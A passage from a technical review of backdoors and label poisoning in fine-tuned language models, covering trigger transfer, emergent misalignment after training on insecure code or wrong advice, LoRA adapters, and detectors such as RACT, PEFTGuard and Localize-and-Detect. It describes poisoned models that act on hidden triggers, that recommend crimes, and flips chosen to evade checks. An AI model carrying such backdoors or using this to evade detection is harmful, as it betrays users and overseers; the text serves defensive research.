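In the new tasks, the trigger often made the poisoned model stop after a character or two instead of repeating "James Bond" as intended. Without the trigger, the model scored 47.4 on the test tasks, slightly above the clean model's 46.2. A trigger can therefore transfer widely without lowering the model's average score on inputs that lack it.

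Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Instructions as Backdoors*, used an entire instruction as the trigger. They rewrote the instructions for about 1% of the training examples, all of which had the target label, and left the texts and their correct labels unchanged. They then took models poisoned on one dataset and tested them, without further training, on 15 other datasets. These datasets covered six kinds of task, including working out what a pronoun refers to and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

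Xu and colleagues report high attack success on the new datasets, but they show the rates only in a chart and tested only their most successfully poisoned models. They also counted any output of the original target label as a success, even when that label, such as "Yes", was the correct answer to the new task.

### Transfer between kinds of review

Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, tested whether backdoors transfer between datasets that share a task. They trained all the weights of the 80-million-parameter model FLAN-T5-small to classify reviews. In one experiment, they added a trigger sentence to 20 negative film and restaurant reviews and flipped the labels to "positive". The trigger then made the model classify every negative review as positive, including those in two datasets it hadn't trained on. On those two datasets,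 a model fine-tuned on clean data made the same mistake on 16% and 6% of the reviews.

In another experiment, they kept the labels correct and added a trigger to 181 positive reviews in SST-2. They tested the trigger on negative reviews from four datasets, then trained the backdoored model further on 20,000 clean Yelp reviews.

| Negative reviews with the trigger | Called positive by a clean fine-tune | By the backdoored model | After further clean training |
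|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (short film reviews) | 9.9% | 99.2% | 86.4% |
| IMDB (full-length film reviews) | 6.7% | 72.9% | 13.2% |
| Yelp (restaurant reviews) | 3.0% | 85.0% | 11.1% |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 3.7% | 77.5% | 12.8% |

The further training nearly removed the backdoor from the other datasets but left most of it in place on SST-2. Raghuram and colleagues suggest that the model had learned the trigger together with words common in SST-2 reviews. On the other datasets, the trigger had to work by itself, and the clean training weakened that more general association.

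Xu and colleagues also found that the backdoor persists. After they trained poisoned models on a different dataset, attacks on the original one still succeeded 74% to 100% of the time. They concluded that further training doesn't remove the backdoor, whereas Raghuram and colleagues recommend further training to stop transfer. These conclusions are compatible, because a backdoor may survive on the data where the model learned it and disappear elsewhere.

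### Why triggers spread more easily than payloads

A simple calculation, which comes from none of these papers, shows why the number of poisoned tasks might matter. Suppose a trigger has an effect $w$ in every task and an additional effect $z_j$ in task $j$. Training on $m$ poisoned tasks makes $w + z_j = 1$ in each of them, but the data don't determine how much of this effect is general. If training favours small changes to the model, it should minimise

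$$\kappa w^2 + \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j^2$$

where $\kappa$ is the relative cost of a change that applies to every task. Substituting $z_j = 1 - w$ and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$w = \frac{m}{m + \kappa}$$

In an unpoisoned task, $z_j$ is zero, so the trigger's whole effect is $w$. If we set $\kappa = 20$ for illustration, $w$ is 0.09 after poisoning two tasks, 0.47 after 18 and 0.64 after 36. This increase resembles the trend in Wan and colleagues' second experiment, though it doesn't explain why the runs with 18 tasks differed so much.

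The formula also suggests that poisoning one task should have little effect on others, which seems to conflict with the other two studies. But Raghuram and colleagues' datasets all involved judging whether a review was positive, so an effect specific to that task would apply to all of them. In Xu and colleagues' attack, the trigger replaced the instruction, which normally identifies the task, so the model had less information from which to learn a task-specific rule.

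Leakage is different because training on clean examples counteracts it. Each clean answer that doesn't mention Guatemala trains the model not to mention it in general, so only the association with poems remains. No clean example contains a rare trigger phrase, so the clean data don't train the model to ignore the phrase in other tasks. A trigger can therefore keep working across tasks, while a payload that depends on the wording of one task tends to appear only in that task.

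### Evidence from LoRA adapters

The evidence on leakage comes mostly from LoRA, unlike most of the evidence on trigger transfer. Raghuram and colleagues say that their results don't depend on the fine-tuning method, but report none for LoRA. Wan and colleagues don't mention LoRA. Xu and colleagues used it for their Llama 2 models but don't say whether they used those models in the transfer test.

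The clearest LoRA result is from Clarke and colleagues' experiment with lists of numbers. The user name Michael made the model answer in German outside the poisoned task, but only if its training had included clean lists. A LoRA adapter can therefore learn a trigger from a single poisoned task and respond to it in others.

Other LoRA experiments tested similar triggers within the same task. Other RFC citations worked in Lelle's classifiers, and near-matches activated the backdoor in Evo 2. These experiments don't show whether a trigger would work in a different task.

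Users can also carry a backdoor into new tasks by merging adapters. *LoRATK* (2024) found that backdoors can remain active after a merge, though less reliably.

No published study appears to have trained a LoRA adapter on flipped class labels from one task and then tested the trigger across a range of unrelated tasks. Wan and colleagues' second experiment would be a good starting point because it varies the number of poisoned tasks while keeping the number of poisoned examples fixed. Repeating it with flipped class labels in the poisoned tasks and adapters of several ranks would show whether LoRA also needs many poisoned tasks before a trigger transfers.

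## Do wrong answers in one subject make a model misbehave elsewhere?

Besides spreading a planted payload from one task to another, narrow fine-tuning can produce bad behaviour that was nowhere in the training data. Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered this effect, called emergent misalignment, in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code that didn't mention its security holes. Afterwards the model praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026).

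Researchers usually measure this misbehaviour by asking the model open questions, such as how to make a quick buck. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer typically counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives the original misalignment rates as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Betley and colleagues picked the eight because they showed interesting behaviour, so 6% is the fairer estimate.

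Two controls helped to narrow down the cause. Training on secure code had no such effect. Nor, for the most part, did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a class on security. The answers in that control were just as insecure, so the important difference seems to be what they implied about the assistant's intentions. (Dubiński and colleagues later found that GPT-4.1 trained on the classroom version did give misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the test questions also mentioned a class. For GPT-4o the rate was only 0.3%.)

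Emergent misalignment is a form of leakage that meets extra conditions. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) require that both the question and the harmful content lie outside the training domain, and that the change isn't just a loss of ability. If a model has learned to give bad medical advice, giving more of it doesn't count as emergent misalignment. The researchers trained rank-32 adapters for eight open-weight models on 13 datasets. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained controls on the same prompts with good answers, and these showed almost no misalignment.

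### Wrong advice

Training a model on wrong answers to ordinary questions is closer to label flipping than training it on insecure code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared right and wrong answers to the same questions in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. This OpenAI study used GPT-4o to write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. GPT-4o also wrote correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong sets of answers for each subject. An obviously wrong answer might tell someone never to see a doctor.

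Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set and tested it on 44 questions. Training on wrong answers caused misalignment in every subject, to a similar degree and more strongly than training on insecure code did, while training on correct answers caused none. A model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when asked for ways to make money quickly.

Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones. The scoring may partly explain this, because models trained on obviously wrong answers more often wrote absurd or satirical replies, which the grader counted as incoherent rather than misaligned.

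To explain the spread, Wang and colleagues split GPT-4o's internal activations into 2.1 million features and looked for those that became more active after training on wrong answers. The most influential one normally responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature in the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned models made them behave better. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character. Strengthening a malicious character lowers the training loss by making harmful advice more probable, but the same character also behaves badly on other subjects.

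Wang and colleagues also produced misalignment with reinforcement learning, in which the reasoning model o3-mini wrote its own answers and a grader rewarded the inaccurate ones. They ran this experiment because the wrong answers used in fine-tuning, which another model had written on request, might have taught the model malice through their wording. A reversed reward carries far less information than a written answer, and is the closest thing in the study to a flipped preference label.

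### How much wrong data does it take?

Wang and colleagues also mixed right and wrong answers, keeping the total at 6,000. Ouyang, T and Jin ran a similar experiment on GPT-4o in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025), using 6,000 examples in each of four subjects, with 10% to 90% of them correct. The percentages below are of the whole training set.

| Study | Subject | Wrong answers needed for visible misalignment |
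|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Health, subtly wrong | 25% |
| Wang and colleagues | Code | 75% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Finance, health and law | More than 75% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Code | No effect at up to 90% |

The figures for Ouyang and colleagues come from the caption to their plot of moral alignment, because their text is inconsistent. According to the abstract, 10–25% incorrect data badly damages performance in the subject but not moral alignment. In the results section, they call the effect on both insignificant, but in the discussion they report that dangerous and misaligned outputs rose tenfold at the same 10–25%. The original GPT-4o gave no dangerous answers in three of the four subjects, so it is unclear what a tenfold rise would mean.

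The study plots the original GPT-4o as the "100% correct" point, although nobody had fine-tuned that model on correct answers. The comparison therefore can't separate the harm done by wrong answers from the effects of fine-tuning in general. Two of the three authors work for Invisible Technologies, which sells training-data services. The company has an interest in the paper's advice to curate data strictly, and that advice implies more danger than the plots show.

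The two studies may disagree about health partly because Ouyang and colleagues tested their models at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable next token. A model that gives a misaligned answer one time in ten under ordinary random sampling could easily give none at temperature 0.

The threshold also depends on the test questions. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even with 90% insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time. When it was asked to answer in a Python template, the rate was 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% with only 20% insecure code. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. GPT-4o then gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road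 trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. The clean data had turned a feature of the poisoned examples into a trigger, as in Clarke and colleagues' experiment with examples of cheating.

### How easily does a model recover?

Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code and trained it further on good examples. After 35 steps of four examples each, misalignment had fallen to 0.1% with secure code and 0.5% with correct health advice. That makes 140 examples, though the paper says 120 in one place and 200 in another. The model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code, so good data from another subject mainly stopped the misalignment from spreading and did less to correct the insecure coding itself.

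Later work suggests this recovery is less complete than it seemed. Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 benign examples, after which it seemed aligned on the usual test questions. With the Python template, it still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, which is low but about ten times the rate without the template.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters alternately on risky and safe financial advice. The model seemed to recover after about 40 safe examples and then resisted further attempts to misalign it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once they matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the model again.

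### Emergent misalignment in LoRA adapters

Wang and colleagues don't say whether their fine-tuning changed all of GPT-4o's weights. The main early evidence on LoRA comes from *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained open-weight models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. According to Wang and colleagues, a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and remained coherent 99% of the time. Models as small as half a billion parameters also showed the effect, as did a model with a rank-1 adapter on a single weight matrix.

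At rank 1, $B$ is a single column $b$ and $A$ a single row $a^{\top}$, so the adapter adds

$$BAx = b\,(a^{\top}x)$$

The adapter always adds the same direction, $b$, and the input determines only how much. A simple update can therefore produce broad misalignment.

*Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from the same group, looked for this direction in the model's activations. Soligo, Turner and colleagues used a rank-1 fine-tune of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and subtracted its average activation on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones:

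$$d = \bar h_{\text{misaligned}} - \bar h_{\text{aligned}}$$

Adding a multiple of $d$ to the original model's activations made it misaligned. Replacing each activation $h$ with $h - (h\cdot\hat d)\,\hat d$, where $\hat d$ is $d$ scaled to length 1, removes the component along $d$. This made several misaligned models better behaved, including models trained on other datasets. Different kinds of bad advice had apparently shifted the model's activations in nearly the same direction.

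Other studies of the Qwen2.5 family support this. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found a small set of directions that were common to four unrelated training subjects and already present before fine-tuning. Blocking these directions in the activations during fine-tuning cut misalignment from 27.7% to zero. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained adapters for a 3-billion-parameter model on the same three kinds of advice as Turner and colleagues, and misalignment ranged from 38.9% to 50.7%. They identified the five attention heads most involved in each adapted model, three of which were the same in all the models. Restoring the original outputs of the five heads reduced misalignment from 50.7% to 12.5% for financial advice, but only from 38.9% to 22.9% for medical advice, so other parts of the model also contribute.

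Whether LoRA makes the spread worse than full fine-tuning seems to depend on the data. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) compared the two on Qwen2.5-32B in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*. After training on insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time with a rank-32 adapter and 0.3% of the time with full fine-tuning. But full fine-tuning on bad medical advice gave a rate of about 19%.

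They suggest that a small adapter uses the malicious persona as a shortcut to make insecure code more probable, while full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn the coding habit without the persona. Full fine-tuning used twice LoRA's learning rate, so undertraining probably doesn't explain the difference, though it might in *PoisonForge*. Misalignment can also arise without the shortcut. When Drake and Eberstadt steered a model fully fine-tuned on medical advice away from the persona direction, misalignment rose from about 19% to 28%.

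### How common is it?

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) provides the best evidence that emergent misalignment is less general than it first appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein trained rank-32 adapters for 12 open-weight models on insecure code and again on secure code, with two random seeds. Each model completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times, and a judge scored the completions. Only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, were significantly more misaligned after insecure code than after secure code with both seeds, and three more were with one seed. GPT-4o also showed the effect, and larger models were generally more susceptible.

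The misalignment appeared late. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure-coding habit by step 8 of 40, after about 1,000 examples, and wasn't yet significantly misaligned. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, Schreiber and Goldstein could have stopped training early enough to avoid it and still kept at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task.

These figures are somewhat optimistic, because a difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real, and the researchers chose each stopping point using the same test they used to judge it safe. Early stopping is also an odd remedy for poisoned data, since the model has already learned to write insecure code by then. It helps a developer who wants the narrow behaviour, or who cares mainly about keeping misbehaviour from spreading to other domains.

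Insecure code affected only two of 12 models, but when Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became misaligned. On average, misalignment appeared after 39% of the task learning, and stopping early never prevented it while keeping 90% of the task learning. Many of the test sentences were about safety and harm, so some of this may be ordinary generalisation from bad medical advice. Still, the result fits the strong effects of bad advice on small models, and suggests that the type of data matters more than whether a model exceeds a certain size.

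Naturally occurring mistakes seem to cause much less misalignment than artificial ones. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 5,000 poor human-written answers to mathematics questions. As long as the model stayed coherent, fewer than 1% of its answers were misaligned. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* that human-written documents didn't reliably cause misalignment, whereas artificial question-and-answer pairs based on the same content did.

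The exception is two datasets of human answers to chemistry questions, which Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) collected from a public forum for *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. Training on the most downvoted answers caused misalignment, but training on the most upvoted answers also caused some, though less, so not all of the misalignment came from the answers being bad.

### Which questions are affected?

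Zhang and colleagues' main concern was why fine-tuning changes the response to some questions more than others. They looked at how similar the model's activations on a test question were to its activations on the training questions, before any fine-tuning. Let $a$ be the activation at the last token of a test question, $\mu$ the average activation over the training questions, and $P$ the projection onto the 128 directions in which the training questions vary most. The overlap is

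$$f = \frac{\lVert P(a - \mu)\rVert}{\lVert a - \mu\rVert}$$

It is 1 if the test question differs from the average training question only in ways that training questions differ from each other, and 0 if the test question differs only in other ways.

They then trained LoRA adapters for 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on insecure code or risky financial advice, and measured how far each question's activation moved. Questions with a higher overlap moved in directions more like those of the training questions. In the middle of the network, a curve based on overlap explained 84% of the variation in this similarity, compared with 3% when they replaced the training directions with random ones. At the last layer, the curve explained only 26%. Similarity also helps explain the leakage between BRCT and RING.

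The result is weaker evidence about misalignment than it may seem, because overlap predicted how the internal activations moved, not how harmful the answers were. The random control is also fairly weak. A set of 128 random directions captures nearly the same share of any activation, so its overlap varies too little to explain much. Directions taken from unrelated questions would better test whether the training questions specifically matter.

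The task may affect how misalignment spreads more than the subject does. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advising, tutoring, criticising and summarising). They trained LoRA adapters on bad answers from one combination at a time. Misalignment spread easily from one subject to another, but usually less from one task to another. A model trained to tutor badly in medicine was therefore more likely to tutor badly in finance than to write bad summaries in medicine. Some tasks also give a model less opportunity to misbehave. For example, a coherent summary of a passage about mathematics can hardly be harmful.

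### Wrong answers that do no harm

Flipped labels are often false without being dangerous, unlike bad medical advice, which is both. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of falsehood alone by using LoRA to fine-tune Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. They sorted the answers into five levels of wrongness. An answer at the lowest level might put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, while one at the highest might have it floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

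In mathematics, misalignment on unrelated questions rose from 4% with the mildest errors to over 60% with the wildest. In all four subjects, misalignment was higher when the training answers were less believable to the original model. Training answers therefore don't have to be harmful to cause misalignment elsewhere. But the mildest errors, which are the most like flipped labels, had the least effect, and the wildest errors differ from the mildest in more than believability. A model may well treat an answer about a floating Eiffel Tower as a sign that it should act foolish or dishonest.

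A second experiment partly deals with this. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues took 12 recent facts and trained the model on a false version of each, using two sets of answers. One set came from a model told to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false. The other came from a model given a detailed description of a world in which the falsehood was true. Training on the second set caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, a result that chance alone would produce about 0.3% of the time. It also made the model believe the false fact more deeply, judging by the model's internal activations. The two sets were also worded differently, so belief may not be the whole explanation.

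Training a model on wrong trivia answers doesn't always make it misaligned. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) repeated an experiment by Dubiński and colleagues in which Qwen3-32B learned to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions. Only 3 of its 721 valid answers to other questions were misaligned. But every training example included an instruction to answer trivia wrongly, which gives the model an innocent reason for the errors, so the result doesn't show that wrong answers alone are harmless. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 in the same way, on answers that Qwen had written, and repeated the instruction in the test, 21.6% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned.

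### Would flipped class labels have the same effect?

No published experiment appears to have fine-tuned a chat model on flipped class labels and then looked for emergent misalignment. When Krishna and colleagues trained adapters on wrong star ratings, they measured only accuracy on other tasks.

There is a good reason to expect a weaker effect from class labels. Suppose training has to choose between a narrow explanation of the data, "in this task the labels are swapped", and a broad one, "this assistant deceives people". If training weighed them as a statistician would, each example $(x, y)$ would change the log-odds of the broad explanation by

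$$\log \frac{P(y \mid x,\ \text{broad})}{P(y \mid x,\ \text{narrow})}$$

With two classes, both explanations predict the same flipped label, so no number of examples changes their relative odds. Written advice can change them because a malicious assistant would choose different words from a merely mistaken one. If that made each answer 1% more probable under the broad explanation, 1,000 examples would multiply its odds by $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000.

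If an attacker flips only some of the labels, the answers of a persona that always deceives won't match the correct labels that remain. At a poisoning rate of 10%, this persona would fit the data far worse than an honest one that sometimes makes mistakes.

However, gradient descent tends to find whichever solution is easiest to reach from the pretrained weights, rather than the best explanation of the data. If the model already has a direction for giving the opposite of the answer it represents as true, an adapter could use that direction to fit flipped labels, and the change might affect other answers. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' results suggest that this is most likely for labels the model can already identify as false, such as "negative" on a glowing review.

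Askin and colleagues offer indirect evidence from an artificial language with no moral content. They pretrained a small model on sequences of invented steps, where each task had two possible answers, such as the first or last step of a sequence. They first trained the model to give one answer everywhere, then trained it to give the other in a single combination of subject and task. The swap spread to other subjects within the same task, but much less to other tasks. It spread further between subjects when the model had originally learned the task well. A swapped answer can therefore spread even when it implies nothing about intent, but it spreads as the same swap. By analogy, flipping the labels of hotel reviews might reverse a model's judgments of restaurants without making it recommend crimes.

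Preference labels are a more plausible cause of emergent misalignment because they reward whole responses. If flipped labels consistently favour harmful or dishonest answers, the model learns from text that contains evidence of intent. The experiment with o3-mini shows that rewarding wrong answers can be enough to cause emergent misalignment. By contrast, a model such as Evo 2 has no human characters to imitate, so the persona explanation gives no reason to expect anything like malice from flipped BRCT labels.

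## How can flipped labels and poisoned adapters be detected?

Someone who has the training data can look for wrong labels directly, but anyone who downloads a finished adapter can examine only its weights and behaviour, and may not know which behaviour to check.

### Comparing adapters of two ranks

RACT (rank-aware curriculum training), Steele's method for finding wrong labels, relies on high-rank adapters memorising more easily than low-rank ones. Its user trains two adapters on the same suspect data, by default with ranks 4 and 16, and calculates each example's loss under both. The difference is

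$$d = \ell_{\text{high}} - \ell_{\text{low}}$$

Both adapters should fit a correct label, which makes $d$ close to zero. If only the high-rank adapter has memorised a wrong label, its loss is much lower than the low-rank adapter's and $d$ is clearly negative. RACT flags every example with $d \le -\tau$, where the user chooses the threshold $\tau$. The user can then train a new low-rank adapter on the remaining examples.

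The probabilities below are invented for illustration. Each is the probability an adapter assigns to the label in the training data, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability.

| Example | Low-rank adapter | High-rank adapter | Losses (low, high) | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label, only the high-rank adapter memorised it | 4% | 60% | 3.22, 0.51 | −2.71 |
| Correct label, easy text | 97% | 98% | 0.03, 0.02 | −0.01 |
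| Correct label, ambiguous text | 30% | 60% | 1.20, 0.51 | −0.69 |
| Wrong label, neither adapter memorised it | 3% | 5% | 3.51, 3.00 | −0.51 |
| Wrong label that follows a simple rule | 92% | 95% | 0.08, 0.05 | −0.03 |

With $\tau = 1$, RACT flags only the first example. Lowering $\tau$ to 0.5 would also catch the fourth, but it would flag the correctly labeled ambiguous text too.

With 30% of AG News labels flipped at random, RACT flagged 91.1% of the wrong labels (recall), and 91.1% of the labels it flagged were wrong (precision). Its F1 score, which combines the two, was therefore also 91.1%. With 120,000 training examples, RACT would find about 32,800 of the 36,000 wrong labels and also flag about 3,200 correct ones. F1 was lower on film reviews (79.6%) and CIFAR-10 photographs (64.9%).

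Precision and recall are equal only when the number of flagged labels matches the number of wrong ones, so the threshold suited this flip rate unusually well. F1 fell to 78.7% with 20% of labels flipped and 82.2% with 40%, in one run each. If RACT had flagged 30% of the data every time, even a perfect ranking would have scored only 80% and 86%, so the threshold may explain most of the drop. A real defender would have the same problem, because they wouldn't know the flip rate.

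Steele attributes RACT's success to the low-rank adapter's lack of capacity. But a rank-4 adapter for this model has about 74,000 independent parameters, twice the number of wrong labels. The low-rank adapter may only memorise more slowly, in which case RACT would stop working if both adapters trained for long enough. RACT also did not improve the final model, whose accuracy on AG News was 91.5%, the same as after ordinary LoRA training on the flipped labels. RACT's main use is therefore to produce a list of labels for someone to check.

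Steele tested RACT only on random flips, and it may miss flips that follow a pattern. If an attacker reverses the label of every hotel review, both adapters can learn that simple rule, so $d$ stays near zero, as in the last row of the table. If the attacker reverses only 80% of the hotel labels, the correct 20% become the exceptions, and RACT would tend to flag those instead.

Flips tied to a trigger also follow a rule. RACT might catch some of them, since Lelle's rank-8 adapters learned a backdoor less reliably than the rank-16 ones, but nobody appears to have tried RACT on such flips.

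### Features that never learned the labels

In October 2026, Dey and Islam tested whether label checks fail because of the statistic they use or the features they apply it to. They flipped 1,500 of the 50,000 training labels for CIFAR-10 photographs with FLIP, which plants a backdoor by changing only labels. One of their checks finds the 20 training images most similar to a given image and counts how many have a different label. The table shows how well this check separated flipped labels from correct ones when the attack targeted dogs and cats.

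| Source of the image features | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Network trained on the flipped labels | 0.546 |
| DINOv2, a public image model trained without labels | 0.967 |
| Same network trained on the correct labels | 0.995 |

A network trained on the flipped labels learns to represent a dog labelled "cat" much like a cat, so the wrong label matches its neighbours' labels, whereas DINOv2 still represents the image like a dog. The last row is a control, since a defender with the correct labels wouldn't need the check.

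Dey and Islam also deleted the suspicious images and retrained the network. Their best check compared each image's DINOv2 features with the average for each class. They compared this check with SPECTRE, which searches the poisoned network's features and is the defence that FLIP's inventors recommend.

| Attack | Defence | Images deleted | Attack success | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
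| Trucks as deer | None | 0 | 99.7% | 89.5% |
| Trucks as deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 1.0% | 90.9% |
| Trucks as deer | Class averages | 2,981 | 0.2% | 92.2% |
| Dogs as cats | None | 0 | 94.7% | 89.3% |
| Dogs as cats | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 51.3% | 89.1% |
| Dogs as cats | Class averages | 2,728 | 24.3% | 91.9% |

Attack success was also about 24% on the other two pairs of classes tested when class averages were used to choose which images to delete. On dogs and cats, a standard method for finding label errors had a slightly higher AUROC than class averages (0.959 against 0.951), but attack success was still 67.3% after deleting the same number of images. A good AUROC doesn't guarantee a safe model because it measures the ranking of the whole dataset, while deletion removes only the top few per cent.

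The check that performed best was also the easiest to evade. It found only 1.4% of the flipped labels that the attacker chose to get past it, while the cruder neighbour check found 58.5% of them.

The frozen base model may already give LoRA users suitable features, because it has never been trained on the suspect labels. Nobody appears to have tested this on text. DINOv2 represents CIFAR-10's classes very well without further training, an advantage that may not carry over to specialised data.

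A neighbour check could also miss an attack on a whole domain. If an attacker reverses every BRCT label, a BRCT variant's nearest neighbours will mostly be other BRCT variants with reversed labels, so the wrong labels will agree with each other as well as the correct ones did.

### Examining a finished adapter

Auditors without the training data can look for poison in the model itself, using several proposed methods with quite different requirements. *PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) introduced a classifier of adapter weights. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) compared a fine-tuned model's output with that of its base model. Hughes and colleagues searched for triggers in the backdoored models of *ToxScreen*.

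| Method | Access needed | What the auditor must supply |
|---|---|---|
| PEFTGuard | The adapter's weights | Example adapters, clean and backdoored, for the same base model |
| Localize-and-Detect | Output and token probabilities from the fine-tuned and base models | A list of tasks that includes the poisoned one |
| ToxScreen's trigger search | The model's weights | The behaviour to look for, and prompts that test for it |

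PEFTGuard multiplies each pair of LoRA matrices to get the full update $BA$, stacks the updates from all the layers, and trains a neural network to tell backdoored adapters from clean ones. Its benchmark contains 13,300 adapters covering several base models and attacks. Accuracy was between 98% and 100% on test adapters from an attack that was also in the training data.

Performance on unseen attacks was much worse. With training on one of four attacks and testing on another, accuracy was between 50% and 64% in 11 of the 12 combinations, where guessing would give 50%. Training a modified method on three attacks raised accuracy on the fourth to between 90% and 95%.

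PEFTGuard also failed when trained on ordinary LoRA adapters and tested on adapters from AdaLoRA, a variant that adjusts the rank during training. Its AUROC was 0.000, so it ranked essentially every backdoored adapter below every clean one. The weights of backdoored and clean adapters clearly differed, but the classifier had learned the wrong sign of that difference for AdaLoRA. The results don't include a separate false-alarm rate. If half the test adapters were clean, an accuracy of 93% would allow a false-alarm rate as high as 14%.

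Localize-and-Detect looks for the kind of attack in *PoisonForge*, where the task itself acts as the trigger. For each of 141 candidate tasks, it measures how much fine-tuning changed the model's next-token probabilities, and it shortlists the three tasks with the largest changes. It then samples 90 responses per shortlisted task from both the base model and the fine-tuned model. If a word or phrase appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's responses and in none of the base model's, it reports the fine-tuned model as poisoned.

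The method identified the correct task for 56 of 108 poisoned Llama-3.1-8B models and 61 of 108 poisoned Qwen2.5-7B models, all trained with LoRA. Many of the attacks it missed were weak. It identified 45 of the 53 Llama attacks that planted their content in at least 60% of responses. It flagged 1 of 30 clean models, a false-alarm rate of 3.3%, though with so few models the true rate could be as high as 15%.

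When the researchers removed the poisoned task from the list of candidates, the method classified 100 of the 108 Llama models as clean. Checking every candidate task instead of three wrongly flagged 21 of the 30 clean models. The more tasks an auditor checks, the more likely some harmless phrase is to pass the threshold.

Localize-and-Detect would probably miss flipped class labels too, because a poisoned classifier still outputs only "positive" or "negative", so there is no new phrase to find. Its first step might still identify the affected domain.

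Hughes and colleagues search for a backdoor's trigger by inserting about 24,000 candidate strings into test prompts, one at a time, and ranking them by how often they produce the harmful behaviour. They tested this method on 28 combinations of model and attack, using models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The true trigger ranked first in 14 combinations and in the top three in 17.

However, the researchers had included the trigger among the candidates and inserted every string at the position used in training. The result shows that triggers often stand out when tested, but it doesn't show that a defender would find them. A defender could test every one-token trigger, but a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 16 billion two-token triggers. Three methods that used gradients to construct a trigger never found the right one.

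The search also produces false hits because some strings make a model misbehave without any backdoor. In one Llama-3.1-8B model trained to drop its refusals, the median candidate string worked on 53% of harmful requests. Hughes and colleagues report that an extra test based on the model's weights removes most of these false hits, but they give no overall false-alarm rate.

### What a false-alarm rate means in practice

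Suppose 1 in 1,000 public adapters is poisoned and a detector catches 95% of the poisoned ones. Nobody knows the real proportion. Among 100,000 adapters, 100 would be poisoned and 99,900 clean.

| False-alarm rate | Poisoned adapters flagged | Clean adapters flagged | Chance that a flagged adapter is poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 49% |

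With a false-alarm rate of 5%, about 98% of the flagged adapters are harmless. Even if the detector caught every poisoned adapter, the chance in the last column would rise only to 2.0%. The detector could still help decide which adapters to examine more closely, but a site that deleted every flagged adapter would remove 53 adapters for each poisoned one.

A negative result is more informative under these assumptions, because only 5 of the 94,910 unflagged adapters, or about 1 in 19,000, would be poisoned. But that depends on the detector catching 95% of the attacks actually in use, and PEFTGuard's results show that performance can fall sharply on an unfamiliar attack.

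Showing that a false-alarm rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean adapters without a single alarm. Localize-and-Detect's main clean test used 30 models.

### Why one check isn't enough

A backdoor that is almost undetectable after fine-tuning may become active often later. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Lai, Carlini and colleagues, November 2026) reports that, on inputs like those in training, poisoned models called an attacker's outside tool at most 0.2% of the time before ordinary reinforcement learning and 40% to 98% of the time after it. On other question sets, the rate after reinforcement learning was 13% to 30%.

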